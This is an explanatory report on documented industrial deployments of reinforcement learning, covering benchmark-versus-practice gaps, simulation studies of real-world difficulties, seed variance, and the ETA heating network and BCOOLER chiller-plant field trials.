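# Reinforcement learning deployed in industry: what the documented cases show about the gap between benchmarks and practice

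## What reinforcement learning is, and what counts as deployment

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its famous results come from games. TD-Gammon learned to excel at backgammon in the 1990s by playing against itself, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and OpenAI Five later beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Companies have tried the same methods on business and engineering decisions, such as how much to bid for an advertising slot, how many units to reorder, or what temperature to set in a cooling plant. Documented cases in which such a system was put to real use are much rarer than the volume of research suggests.

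Most machine learning is supervised, which means that people supply examples with the right answers and the program learns to reproduce them. Li (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, says reinforcement learning (RL) differs in two ways. First, the feedback is a score, and you can't tell from a score whether another action would have done better. Second, each action affects later situations, which is the reason to use RL. Rawat (2026) argues in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that when a firm's current choice doesn't affect later situations, supervised prediction or a contextual bandit is enough. A contextual bandit is a simpler method that learns which option works best in each situation, one decision at a time.

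### States, actions, rewards and values

Facebook's notification system, which Rawat describes in detail, illustrates the basic terms of RL. The *action* is the choice to send or drop each candidate notification. The *state* is what the system observes before it acts. The *reward* is a number that arrives afterwards, calculated with a formula that engineers have to write. Facebook's formula counts activity and interactions and subtracts a penalty for each notification sent. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and it is what RL produces. The reward is only a proxy for what the company wants. Without the penalty, a policy could score well by sending nearly every notification.

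What the policy maximises is the sum of rewards to come, which researchers call the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, interpret $\gamma$ as the chance that the process continues after each step, so the policy looks ahead about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Meta's system for bidding on advertising slots makes a decision every minute with $\gamma = 0.9998$, so it looks ahead about 5,000 minutes, or three and a half days.

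The *value function* $V(s)$ gives the return to expect from state $s$. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V(s) = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V(s') \mid s, a \,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In words, the value of a situation is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

Suppose a plant has one pump, which is either sound or worn. An operator with a sound pump can run it hard, which earns 10 today and leaves it worn for good, or run it gently, which earns 7 and keeps it sound. A worn pump earns 4 a day forever. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the worn pump has a value of $4/(1-0.9) = 40$, so running hard today is worth $10 + 0.9 \times 40 = 46$. Running gently every day is worth $7/(1-0.9) = 70$, which is 24 more, although it earns 3 less today. The better choice depends on $\gamma$,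 which an engineer picks. Below $\gamma = 0.5$, running hard is worth more.

Anyone who knows the rules of this plant can solve the equation by hand. RL is for cases where nobody can write the rules down, or where there are too many states to go through one by one. The program starts with guesses, such as zero everywhere, and after each step it moves its estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. After one gentle day and one hard day, its estimates are 7 and 10, so the hard day wrongly looks better. If each new estimate replaces the old one, the value of the worn pump rises from 4 to 7.6 to 10.84 and gradually approaches 40. The program therefore has to keep trying actions that look worse, which is called *exploration*, and it has to try them many times. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network represents the estimates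 or the policy, and the method is called deep RL.

In the pump example, the single hard day has ruined the pump, so the learner needs a new one to find out more about running a pump gently.

### Benchmark conditions and operating conditions

Rawat uses the phrase "simulator omnipotence" to describe the position of most RL researchers, who own the process that generates the data, can try any action, and can produce millions of runs for almost no money. Benchmarks, the standard tasks on which researchers compare methods, are mostly games and simulators of this kind. The learner can restart any number of times, and a terrible action doesn't damage any real equipment. The reward is part of the task, so nobody has to argue about what it should be. Researchers usually run the final test in the same program they used for training.

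Alibaba's engineers trained a bidding policy for search advertisements in a simulator built from auction logs and ran 200 billion simulated auctions in about two hours. The live system handled around 100 million auctions a day, so gathering the same experience there would have taken more than five years.

A company or a plant offers very little of this. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019), the standard account of the contrast, lists nine challenges that researchers later built into simulated tests. A real system has no separate training environment, so every exploratory action affects real equipment or customers. Often there is only one copy of the system. The operator's old records cover a narrow range of behaviour because the previous controller kept the system running properly, and they contain few violations of the safety limits.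 The owners may not have a clear idea of what they want either. Once a policy starts to improve one measure, they discover others that it must not harm. An older controller may take over if the policy breaches a limit, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn against designing a policy that relies on this.

At Meta, an under-trained bidding policy could lose millions of dollars within hours, Rawat reports, so the engineers never ran one on live traffic. To explore other bids, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 5% to the existing rule's bids, on a fraction of traffic, for two weeks. Even this reduced performance by about half a percent and was close to the maximum acceptable on the platform. The learner's only data on alternatives to the existing rule came from these small deviations.

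Real systems also change. Gazi and colleagues find that most successes of deep RL met two conditions: the learner could interact at length with the target system or a very accurate simulator of it, and the target did not change much afterwards. The racing game Gran Turismo meets both, because the policy is used in the same simulator it was trained in. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) describe four ways the second condition fails. The policy's own actions change the environment, as when recommendations change people's tastes. Outside factors such as seasons, ageing hardware and markets change it too. The third way is that the operator's goals change, and the fourth is that situations arise that training did not cover.

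Behdin and colleagues conclude that a deployed policy should never stop learning, whereas most policies, including AlphaGo's, stay fixed once training ends. They identify the problem more convincingly than they support their solution. One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and collects fresh data for a new version of its policy every hour and a half to two hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Those figures do not separate the benefit of constant updating from the benefit of using RL at all. A policy that changes during the day is also harder to check before it acts.

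### Kinds of evidence

Papers on "real-world" RL rest on very different kinds of evidence, and the label tells a reader little about which kind to expect.

The most common is the *simulator result*, in which researchers both train and test the policy in simulation. Three reviews of heating and cooling in buildings show how few studies go further. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) covers both RL and model predictive control, an older method that plans ahead with an explicit model of the building. It found that 4% of 2,892 papers centred on a field demonstration. An earlier review that it cites looked at RL alone and found that about 11% of 77 studies took place in real buildings. *Reinforcement learning for HVAC control in intelligent buildings*, which covers work since 2019, puts the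 share at 23%. The reviews differ in scope, so the rising percentages do not establish a trend, but in all three a large majority of studies did not take place in a real building. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that simulator results also predominate in RL for networks of connected devices, but gives no percentage.

A *backtest* scores a policy on historical data as if it had been in use at the time. In 2006, Nevmyvaka and colleagues backtested a policy for selling blocks of shares, using a year and a half of NASDAQ order records timed to the millisecond. Real data are a clear advantage over a made-up market. But the recorded traders never saw the policy's orders, so a backtest has to make assumptions about how they would have responded.

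In a *field trial*, the policy acts on the real system for a limited time and in a limited place. From March to June 2015, a Chinese budget hotel chain used an RL system to set the average room discount at five Shanghai hotels. Rawat reports that revenue per available room rose by 11.8% compared with a weighted mix of other hotels in the city. The mix was necessary because the chain could not charge different guests different prices at the same time, which ruled out an ordinary randomised test. Field trials can still be unreliable. Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the building demonstrations they reviewed used experimental protocols that could give misleading estimates of performance.

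A *live deployment* is part of ordinary operations, with no planned end. At YouTube, an RL policy became one of several programs that select candidate videos for a separate ranking model to order, and one new version raised watch time by 0.85% over the previous one. Such measurements can be very precise. Meta ran two tests of its bidding policy, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion ad views, and measured gains of 0.17% and 0.16%, both statistically significant.

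Another category is *designs made with RL but not run by it*. Google's chip designers have used an RL program called AlphaChip to place components on a chip. The policy has no role after the layout goes to manufacturing, and the finished product is an ordinary chip. Meta's bidder is a borderline case. After training, the engineers discarded the neural networks and kept only a couple of dozen tuned numbers, which they wrote into their existing bidding rule. The rule still uses those numbers to set live bids every minute, so the case belongs with the live deployments.

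Roboticists have a finer scale for part of this range. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025) sort papers into six levels, from tests in simulation only (level 0), through limited and then varied laboratory conditions, to confined and then varied real-world conditions, and commercial products (level 5). The levels are based on where a policy has worked and don't show which alternatives it outperformed. Tang and colleagues add that many papers describe only a single real-world trial.

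### What counts as deployed

Behdin and colleagues define deployment as putting a trained policy into its intended environment, where it makes real decisions. That definition includes an exhibition match of Go, as well as a system the public knows nothing about except that it exists. The rest of this report uses a stricter definition, under which an RL system is deployed when its learned output affects real operations and its builders have documented what that output controlled and how they measured its effect. The output can be an action, a value estimate used by another program, a set of tuned numbers or a chip layout. This report excludes language models, which many companies train partly with RL, because RL is a step in their training and the product is an ordinary model.

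Few published systems pass a test of this sort. In a chapter on field applications, Rawat asks for slightly more: what the learner controlled, how it reached production, what safeguards and fallbacks surrounded it, and how the firm measured the effect. Many papers described as "real-world" fail because they contain only simulator or backtest results. Wu and colleagues, for example, say in a 2018 paper on advertisement bidding that their method is in industrial use, but their results come from a simulator and recorded datasets, with no live traffic. Rawat's closing table of confirmed cases names ten systems apart from language models, including AlphaChip and a cooling trial in two buildings. The table is a selection, and the chapter leaves out robotics and games, so the count is incomplete, but ten is still a small number compared with thousands of papers. Nearly all the confirmed cases come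 from a handful of very large technology companies, which have the necessary traffic, records and engineers.

Reported gains also tend to be smaller in live use. Rawat puts typical improvements over a live incumbent at one or two percent, and those in simulations and backtests at anywhere from tens of percent to more than a hundred. The hotel trial is an exception, as is Alibaba's search advertising, where the policy raised purchases per unit of cost by 13% across a thousand competing advertisers. The comparison also mixes different tasks and baselines, since a live policy has to beat a method that a company has spent years tuning, while a simulated one may be compared with something much weaker. Google's work on video compression allows a closer comparison. An RL controller that decides how finely to encode each frame saved 6.28% of the data at equal quality on a test set of stored clips,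 and about 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. These figures come from separate evaluations, so the difference between them only roughly indicates how much of the gain is lost in deployment.

Documented deployments are also only some of the deployments that exist. Firms have little reason to write up RL projects that failed, which makes RL look more dependable than it is. Firms whose projects make money may prefer to keep the details from competitors, which makes RL look rarer than it is. Nobody outside the companies can say how large either effect is.

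## Simulation experiments that add real-world difficulties

When a policy does worse on a real plant than it did in a simulator, the reason is hard to find, because the plant has slow sensors, worn parts and safety limits all at once. In a simulator, researchers can add these difficulties one at a time and measure what each one costs. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, did this for the nine challenges that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had listed in 2019. All nine are familiar in industry:

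1. Limited experience: a plant controller that acts once an hour makes only 8,760 decisions a year.
2. Delays: a recommender system, which picks items to show to users, may wait weeks to learn whether a suggestion worked.
3. Many inputs and outputs: a data centre's cooling system has a large number of sensors and controls.
4. Constraints: a machine's temperature must stay below a limit, during training as well as afterwards.
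5. Hidden and changing conditions: a pump loses efficiency as it ages, and no sensor measures the wear.
6. Several objectives: the owners of a recommender want engagement, revenue, variety and low costs.
7. Real-time decisions: a recommender has to answer a user's request within milliseconds.
8. Learning from records: data-centre operators tolerate little exploration, so a new policy has to start from the old controller's logs.
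9. Explanations: after a fault, plant operators need to find out why the policy acted as it did.

The 2020 study simulates all of these except explanations, which are hard to score objectively.

### One difficulty at a time

The researchers released their tests as free software called realworldrl-suite. It modifies the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that a policy has to move. In the main experiments, the policy had to swing up a pole on a cart, or make a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a humanoid walk. The researchers trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, and did five runs of 30,000 episodes for each setting. Scores range from 0 to 1,000.

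To simulate a delay, the software holds back each action or observation for a set number of time steps. Scores fell as the delay grew towards 20 steps. Late rewards did much less harm, with scores dropping significantly only when rewards came about 100 steps late, except on the humanoid, where they dropped sooner. This is probably because the learner can still connect a late reward with the action that earned it, whereas a policy with late observations reacts to a position the body has already left.

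Faulty sensors also lowered scores. At low fault levels, a sensor that froze at its last reading did less harm than one that dropped to zero. Irrelevant readings did little harm. With up to 100 extra inputs of pure noise, the algorithms still reached their best scores on three of the four tasks, though sometimes more slowly. This is mildly encouraging for plants with hundreds of sensors, but the study did not test extra controls, which give a policy more to explore.

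To test changing conditions, the researchers altered the simulated bodies that trained D4PG policies controlled, for example by lengthening the pole or changing the friction. Many of the policies failed completely. Domain randomisation exposes the learner to such changes by varying the bodies during training, but it slowed learning, and wider variation slowed it more.

For constraints, the cart had to stay on part of its track, limit its acceleration and keep the pole from turning fast near the top. A policy that ignored these limits broke them more often as they tightened. The simplest repair is to put the limits into the reward:

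$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{limits}}$$

Here $r_{\text{limits}}$ counts the limits that the policy respects in that step, and an engineer chooses the weight $\alpha$. Violations fell quickly as $\alpha$ increased, but too high a value ruined performance on the task. No value of $\alpha$ guarantees that the policy will never break a limit.

D4PG failed on all four tasks when it learned only from records, even though the records came from policies that had reached about 75% of full performance. CRR, an algorithm that learns from records by imitating the better actions in them, performed decently on the walker and the four-legged robot but failed on the other two tasks. Larger sets of records made little difference.

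### All the difficulties together

The researchers then combined most of the difficulties at three strengths, leaving out constraints and competing objectives. In the easy version, actions and observations are delayed by three steps and rewards by ten steps. There are ten irrelevant inputs and a little noise, each sensor has a 1% chance of freezing or dropping out for a step, and the body varies slightly (the pole's length by up to 10%). The medium version doubles the delays, and the hard version at least triples them. The scores below are listed with D4PG first and DMPO second.

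| Task | Undisturbed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 / 859 | 482 / 464 | 175 / 156 | 108 / 138 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 / 978 | 514 / 474 | 75 / 65 | 60 / 63 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 / 998 | 788 / 568 | 268 / 180 | 281 / 145 |
| Humanoid | 934 / 788 | 103 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Each of the easy difficulties left scores close to the best possible when applied alone. Together they reduced D4PG's score by 44% on the cart and 89% on the humanoid. A policy can therefore pass separate tests for delay and noise but fail when the two occur together. The four-legged robot, the most stable of the bodies, lost the least under D4PG, although it has more inputs and controls than the cart or the walker.

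The single-difficulty tests are good evidence about causes because everything else stays the same. If the score falls after the researchers add a delay, the fall must come from the delay or from chance. The combined test adds all the difficulties at once, so it doesn't show which combinations lowered the score. Both algorithms also kept hyperparameters (training settings that engineers choose, such as the learning rate) that suited the undisturbed tasks, so retuning might have recovered some of the loss.

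Neither kind of test can show how severe a difficulty is in a particular industry. The researchers set the strength of each difficulty according to how their algorithms performed, not by measuring real pumps or recommender systems. A delay of three steps may be trivial for a boiler but serious for a robot arm. Engineers would have to measure a plant's delays, noise and wear to rank the nine challenges for it.

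### Random seeds

D4PG scored slightly higher on the four-legged robot at the hard setting than at the medium one. Extra delay and noise are unlikely to have helped. Each score had a standard deviation above 120 points, so chance is a better explanation.

A *random seed* is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In RL it determines the neural network's starting weights, the exploratory actions and any simulated noise. Runs that differ only in their seeds often end with very different results, because a learner's actions produce the data it trains on. A run that finds a good action early by chance collects useful experience from then on, while another run may never find that action.

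Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated robot run, changing only the random seed. They then split the ten training runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the two averages was statistically significant. Colas and colleagues (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, note that every deep RL paper in Henderson's review used five seeds or fewer.

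Experiments with few runs can easily miss rare failures. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues describe a simple test task on which DQN, a standard algorithm, does very badly in about 5% of runs. An experiment with ten runs has a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of containing no such failure, in which case it will overstate DQN's average performance and understate how much its performance varies. With five runs the chance is 77%. About 30 runs gave an accurate average on this task, but Patterson and colleagues warn that even 30 can be too few.

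Agarwal and colleagues (2021) propose the interquartile mean as a way to manage with fewer runs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. It drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. Patterson and colleagues think it works well across a collection of games, where a few trivial or impossible ones would distort the average. On a single task, it can discard the failures a user needs to know about. Some of Patterson and colleagues' DQN learners flew a simulated lunar lander into space, and others learned to jump off a cliff every time.

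Engineers who train in a simulator can discard a failed run. A company whose policy learns on live equipment gets only one run.

Benchmark rules can also hide bad runs. In Mountain Car, a classic task where a weak car must get up a hill, early learners often needed thousands of steps for their first attempt. A later version of the benchmark puts the car back at the start after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues found that a neural-network method scored much better, and varied much less, with the shorter limit.

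### Choosing the best of several noisy runs

Noise is more misleading when researchers choose which results to report. Suppose a method scores either 400 or 600 on each run, with equal probability, so its true average is 500. A researcher adds a new setting that has no effect, tries eight values of it with one run each, and reports the best. The chance that at least one run scores 600 is $1 - (1/2)^8$, or 99.6%, so the setting will almost always seem to improve the method by 20%.

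Averaging reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the researcher does five runs for each value, an average of 560 or more needs at least four good runs, which has a probability of 6/32. The chance that at least one of the eight values reaches that average is $1 - (26/32)^8$, or about 81%, so the researcher will usually report a gain of 12% or more. Trying more values makes a false gain even more likely.

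Patterson and colleagues call this *maximisation bias*. If $\bar{G}_h$ is the measured average score for setting $h$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_h \bar{G}_h\right] \geq \max_h \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{G}_h\right]$$

On average, the best measured score is at least as high as the best setting's true score, and it is usually higher when runs are noisy. The usual remedy is to run the top-scoring setting again with new seeds and report only the new runs. In the example, this brings the expected score back to 500. Henderson and colleagues found it was not uncommon for researchers to skip this step and report their best few runs.

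### Tuning

The example assumes a setting that has no effect, but many hyperparameters have a large effect. Henderson and colleagues changed the policy network in PPO, a widely used algorithm, from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300. Its score on a simulated hopping robot fell from 2,790 to 61. The same change raised the score of TRPO, a closely related algorithm, from 2,674 to 2,980. The choice of software also affected scores. Three implementations of one algorithm, with networks of the same size, scored 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 on the running robot. Each score is an average of five runs, but chance is very unlikely to explain a drop as large as PPO's.

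Comparisons are unreliable when one side gets more tuning than the other. Patterson and colleagues describe a new method that looked much better than DQN at landing a simulated spacecraft. DQN still had settings suited to a different task, and it improved greatly once they retuned it. The same thing can happen when engineers spend months adjusting a policy and leave the existing controller at its default settings.

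A company also needs somewhere to tune the settings. Patterson and colleagues point out that trying even a handful on a real data centre's cooling system can be unrealistic. In supervised learning, engineers hold back part of their data and choose the settings that do best on it, but RL has no general equivalent. Engineers can accept the software's defaults, tune on similar simulated tasks, or tune in a simulator built from the plant's records. The last option allows as many trials as they like, but building a simulator that stays accurate over long sequences of decisions is still largely an unsolved problem.

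### Newer algorithms and better problem design

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tanaka and Mahmood tested the effect of seeds on a much larger scale, with 100 runs on each of 59 simulated control tasks. PPO failed to swing up a pendulum in 30% of its runs. They measured spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, as a share of the possible range of scores. This spread never exceeded 5% for the supervised programs they trained for comparison.

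Newer algorithms do not always perform more consistently. TD-MPC, a 2022 algorithm that learns a model of the task and uses it to plan ahead, varied least of the four that Tanaka and Mahmood compared and also needed the least data. Its 2024 successor, TD-MPC2, varied more. Rainbow, a later extension of DQN, varied about as much as DQN on five Atari games. None of these runs included the added delays, broken sensors or changing bodies of the 2020 study, so they do not show whether TD-MPC would lose less performance than D4PG did.

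Some failures that look like weaknesses of an algorithm come from how engineers set up the problem. Schäfer, Krau and colleagues (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, used a laboratory helicopter, a beam that carries two motors and can only tilt up and down. The policy sets a voltage between −24 and 24 every tenth of a second, and the beam has to follow a series of target angles. They used PPO with its default hyperparameters throughout and changed only how the problem was set up.

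In the original set-up, each episode lasted 80 seconds, started level and used the same sequence of targets. The new set-up had random targets, random starting angles and very long episodes, and rescaled all inputs and outputs to between −1 and 1. A further version added a penalty for fluctuating voltage. The goal was an average error of 4° or less. The table gives the average number of steps for the runs that reached this goal. Each simulated row covers ten runs of a million steps.

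| Set-up | Runs that reached 4° | Steps needed | Final error | Average voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 10 | – | 6.88° | 2.8 |
| Original with rescaling | 10 of 10 | 63,000 | 2.91° | 8.8 |
| All changes | 10 of 10 | 40,000 | 3.05° | 21.5 |
| All changes except rescaling | 6 of 10 | 595,000 | 3.72° | 3.8 |
| All changes with voltage penalty | 10 of 10 | 26,000 | 3.08° | 4.3 |
| The same, on the real device | 1 of 1 | 200,000 | 3.58° | 3.9 |

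Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the changes work best in combination, but their figures suggest that rescaling mattered most. Rescaling alone increased the number of runs that reached the goal from zero to all ten, while none of the other changes alone got more than four runs there. Adding the other changes to rescaling made learning faster but did not make the final policy more accurate.

The voltage column shows a different problem. With all the changes but no penalty, the policy averaged 21.5 volts out of a possible 24, which means it was switching the motors between their extremes. This does no harm in a simulator where motors never overheat or wear out. Adding the penalty cut the average to 4.3 volts with almost no change in accuracy, so a lower-voltage policy had been possible, but the original reward did not favor it.

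The last row comes from training from scratch on the real helicopter. The learner needed about five and a half hours of operation to reach 4°, compared with 43 minutes of simulated time. Schäfer and colleagues ran this experiment only once, so some of the difference may be due to the random seed.

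## Simulator and real plant compared: heating and cooling

Schäfer and colleagues compared learning in a simulator with learning on a device, but an engineer who moves a trained policy from a simulator to a plant also needs to know whether it still beats the controller already in use. The most direct published measurement comes from the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where engineers ran the same two controllers in a simulator and on a real heating network. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL beat the existing rule-based controller in the simulator but performed worse than it on the plant.

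### The ETA heating network

The network supplies heat to production machines and the building. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler makes only heat. The controller can charge or discharge an insulated storage tank, so it can run the combined units when electricity is expensive and keep the heat for later. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the heat sources and the consumers and has no controls of its own. The target temperature is 70 °C when the factory is producing and 55 °C when only the building needs heat.

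Every three minutes the policy receives the temperatures at three heights in each tank, the demand for heat and electricity, current energy prices, the operating mode, and the status of each device, but no forecasts. It then turns each power unit and the boiler off, or on at one of two preset temperatures, and sets the storage tank to charge, discharge or idle. With three options for each of the four devices, there are 81 combinations. The engineers derived these options from the existing rules, which made the policy more stable in operation but ruled out every setting in between.

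Frequent starts wear out the power units, and their manufacturer specifies an average run of at least three hours. The engineers enforced a three-hour minimum with an *action mask*, which removes options from the policy's choices. Here it prevented the policy from switching off a unit that had run for less than three hours. The engineers also kept the old rules as a *fallback controller*. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the rules take over until it returns to that range, and then the policy resumes.

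The simulator is written in Modelica, a language for modelling physical equipment, and includes the plant's tanks, burners and local control software. The engineers calibrated it with measurements from the plant. In a two-day check, its totals for electricity and gas differed from the measured totals by 6% and 5%. They trained the policy with PPO on simulated weeks. The reward combined energy and maintenance costs with penalties for low temperatures, frequent starts and short runs.

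| | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of the power units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

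RL cut the operating cost by 18% in the simulator but raised it by 4% on the plant. The temperature shortfall was a larger failure, at three times that of the rule-based controller. The policy still ran the plant stably, with slightly lower emissions.

The reversal arose partly because the rules were five percentage points more efficient on the plant than in the simulator, while RL was about equally efficient in both. The real and simulated tests covered different periods, so this may be a coincidence. But a simulator that underestimates the existing controller will overstate a new policy's advantage, even if it predicts the new policy's own results correctly.

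In both settings the policy never used the second power unit, kept the storage tank permanently active, and switched it frequently between charging and discharging. This steadied the temperatures in the simulator but did not exploit changes in the electricity price. Lademann and colleagues give three connected reasons: the policy had no forecasts, the reward may have given too little weight to long-term costs, and the discount factor gave too little weight to later savings. With a decision every three minutes, a day contains 480 steps, so a one-day horizon requires a discount factor of about 0.998, while a common default of 0.99 gives a horizon of only five hours.

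These reasons explain why the policy did not save more, but they applied equally in the simulator, where it won. Lademann and colleagues point to the simulator as the source of the difference between the two settings. Several of its calibrated values ended up at the edge of their allowed range, which suggests that something in the model or the measurements was wrong. Also, the 5–6% error is for total energy over two days, and a model can get that total right while wrongly predicting how a tank's temperature changes in the minutes after a valve opens. A policy that constantly switches the tank depends on those short-term changes. This is a plausible explanation of the temperature shortfall, though the experiment did not test it separately.

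The test lasted only three days. The engineers controlled the demand for heat and electricity, but they could not choose the tanks' starting temperatures, which differed between the two runs. A tank that starts hot saves fuel, and over three days that could explain the 4% cost difference. Starting temperatures are a less convincing explanation for the shortfall being 2.4 K larger. The RL result also includes any time the fallback controller spent in charge, so the figures measure the policy and its safeguard together.

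Besides the rules, the alternatives to reinforcement learning included model predictive control and a market-based method in which devices bid to supply heat. The group's public data, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, include runs with both.

### BCOOLER

DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested BCOOLER, an RL system for chiller plants, which make the cold water that cools large buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the live trials at a university campus and at a commercial building with shops, apartments and a clinic. The companies had no accurate simulator of either plant, so BCOOLER learned from the plants' own data instead.

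The existing controller was a set of hand-written rules. Every five minutes, BCOOLER could replace the rules' settings with its own, such as the temperature of the water leaving each chiller and the number of pumps running. It had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on later sensor readings. A program can check the action limits before it acts, but it has to predict whether the readings will stay within their limits, because nobody can be certain how warm the water will be in 15 minutes.

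BCOOLER makes these predictions with ten neural networks, which have the same design but different random starting weights. Each network estimates the plant's energy use and the sensor readings that would follow an action. Where the networks have seen plenty of similar data they tend to agree, and where they have seen little they tend to differ, so the spread of their answers is a rough measure of uncertainty. For a reading that must stay below a limit $u$, BCOOLER keeps an action $a$ only if

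$$\mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of the ten predictions in state $s$, $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ sets the safety margin. Luo and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$. Suppose the water must stay below 45 °F. An action with an average prediction of 44.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 passes, at 44.7. An action with a lower average of 43.9 but a standard deviation of 1.5 fails, at 45.4.

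The program applies this test to as many as 100,000 candidate actions. It usually picks the passing action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. In the 5% of decisions when it explores, it still considers only actions that pass the test, but uncertainty counts in an action's favour.

BCOOLER was trained partly on data it gathered while running the plant, so its training was not purely offline, meaning from old records alone. The engineers started with less than a year of records from when the rules ran the plant, and the rules had kept many settings constant. The early networks could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone, which made them useless for choosing settings. The engineers removed most of the sensor inputs and wrote dozens of checks based on known physical relationships, such as the energy wasted by running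 too many chillers at low load. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. One remedy was to discard the old records, although they were about ten times as plentiful, and train only on the data BCOOLER had gathered. The engineers retrained the networks every day, and each day added only about 300 examples.

The rules also served as the fallback controller, taking over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible action. Staff at either company could also switch BCOOLER off. In each case, a person at Trane had to switch it on again, unlike at the ETA factory. This reduces operating time somewhat, but it gives engineers a chance to find the fault before the policy repeats it.

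### Alternating days

To measure savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and the rules for three months at each site. This is a form of *switchback experiment*, which alternates two methods over blocks of time in the same place. The two controllers cannot run side by side because a building has only one chiller plant, and a comparison with the previous year would mix the controller's effect with the effects of changes in weather and occupancy. With daily alternation, both controllers run in similar weather, and each runs on every day of the week once a fortnight because a week has an odd number of days.

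One controller can leave the water or rooms unusually warm or cold, which would affect the next controller's results. Luo and colleagues therefore dropped the first two hours after each change of controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

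BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rules at the campus and 13% less at the commercial building, and kept within the sensor limits about as often. Trane had tuned the rules before the trial, so they were probably better than the average chiller plant's. BCOOLER saved energy partly by running the cooling towers harder, which made colder water for the chillers and saved more power there than the towers used. When a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F too high, BCOOLER compensated by setting that chiller to 47 °F to get water at the permitted 45 °F.

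The trials took place as the weather turned cooler, and BCOOLER saved most when the temperature and load were low, so a hot summer would probably have produced smaller savings. The savings also grew during the trials, but this happened while the engineers were fixing software and the weather was changing, so the growth isn't clear evidence of learning.

### Why BCOOLER succeeded and the ETA policy did not

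The two projects differ in too many other ways to show that policies should learn from real plants rather than simulators.

| | ETA heating network | BCOOLER |
|---|---|---|
| Source of experience | Simulator | Plant records and its own live decisions |
| Changes during the trial | None reported | Daily retraining, software fixes |
| Treatment of limits | Penalties in the reward | Filter with a safety margin |
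| Goal | Low cost with changing prices, steady supply | Low energy use |
| Look-ahead | A day or more to exploit prices | 15 minutes |
| Real test | 3 days for each controller | 3 months at each site, alternating days |

The difference in how far ahead the two systems look probably matters a great deal. The ETA policy had to decide in the morning whether to store heat for the evening, and simulator errors can build up over hundreds of steps. BCOOLER predicts only three steps ahead. Its engineers gave the decision with the longest-lasting consequences, how many chillers to run, to a hand-written rule. The remaining problem is close to a contextual bandit. BCOOLER therefore shows that learning on a real plant can work for a problem simplified in this way, but it is weak evidence about problems like ETA's.

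Simulator training has also worked elsewhere. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) lists two trials, lasting 5 and 30 days, in a residential unit of a Swiss demonstration building. Policies trained in neural-network simulators saved 27% and 26–32% of heating energy against measured baselines. A simulator can evidently be good enough for a small heating system, so the ETA result doesn't rule out simulator training.

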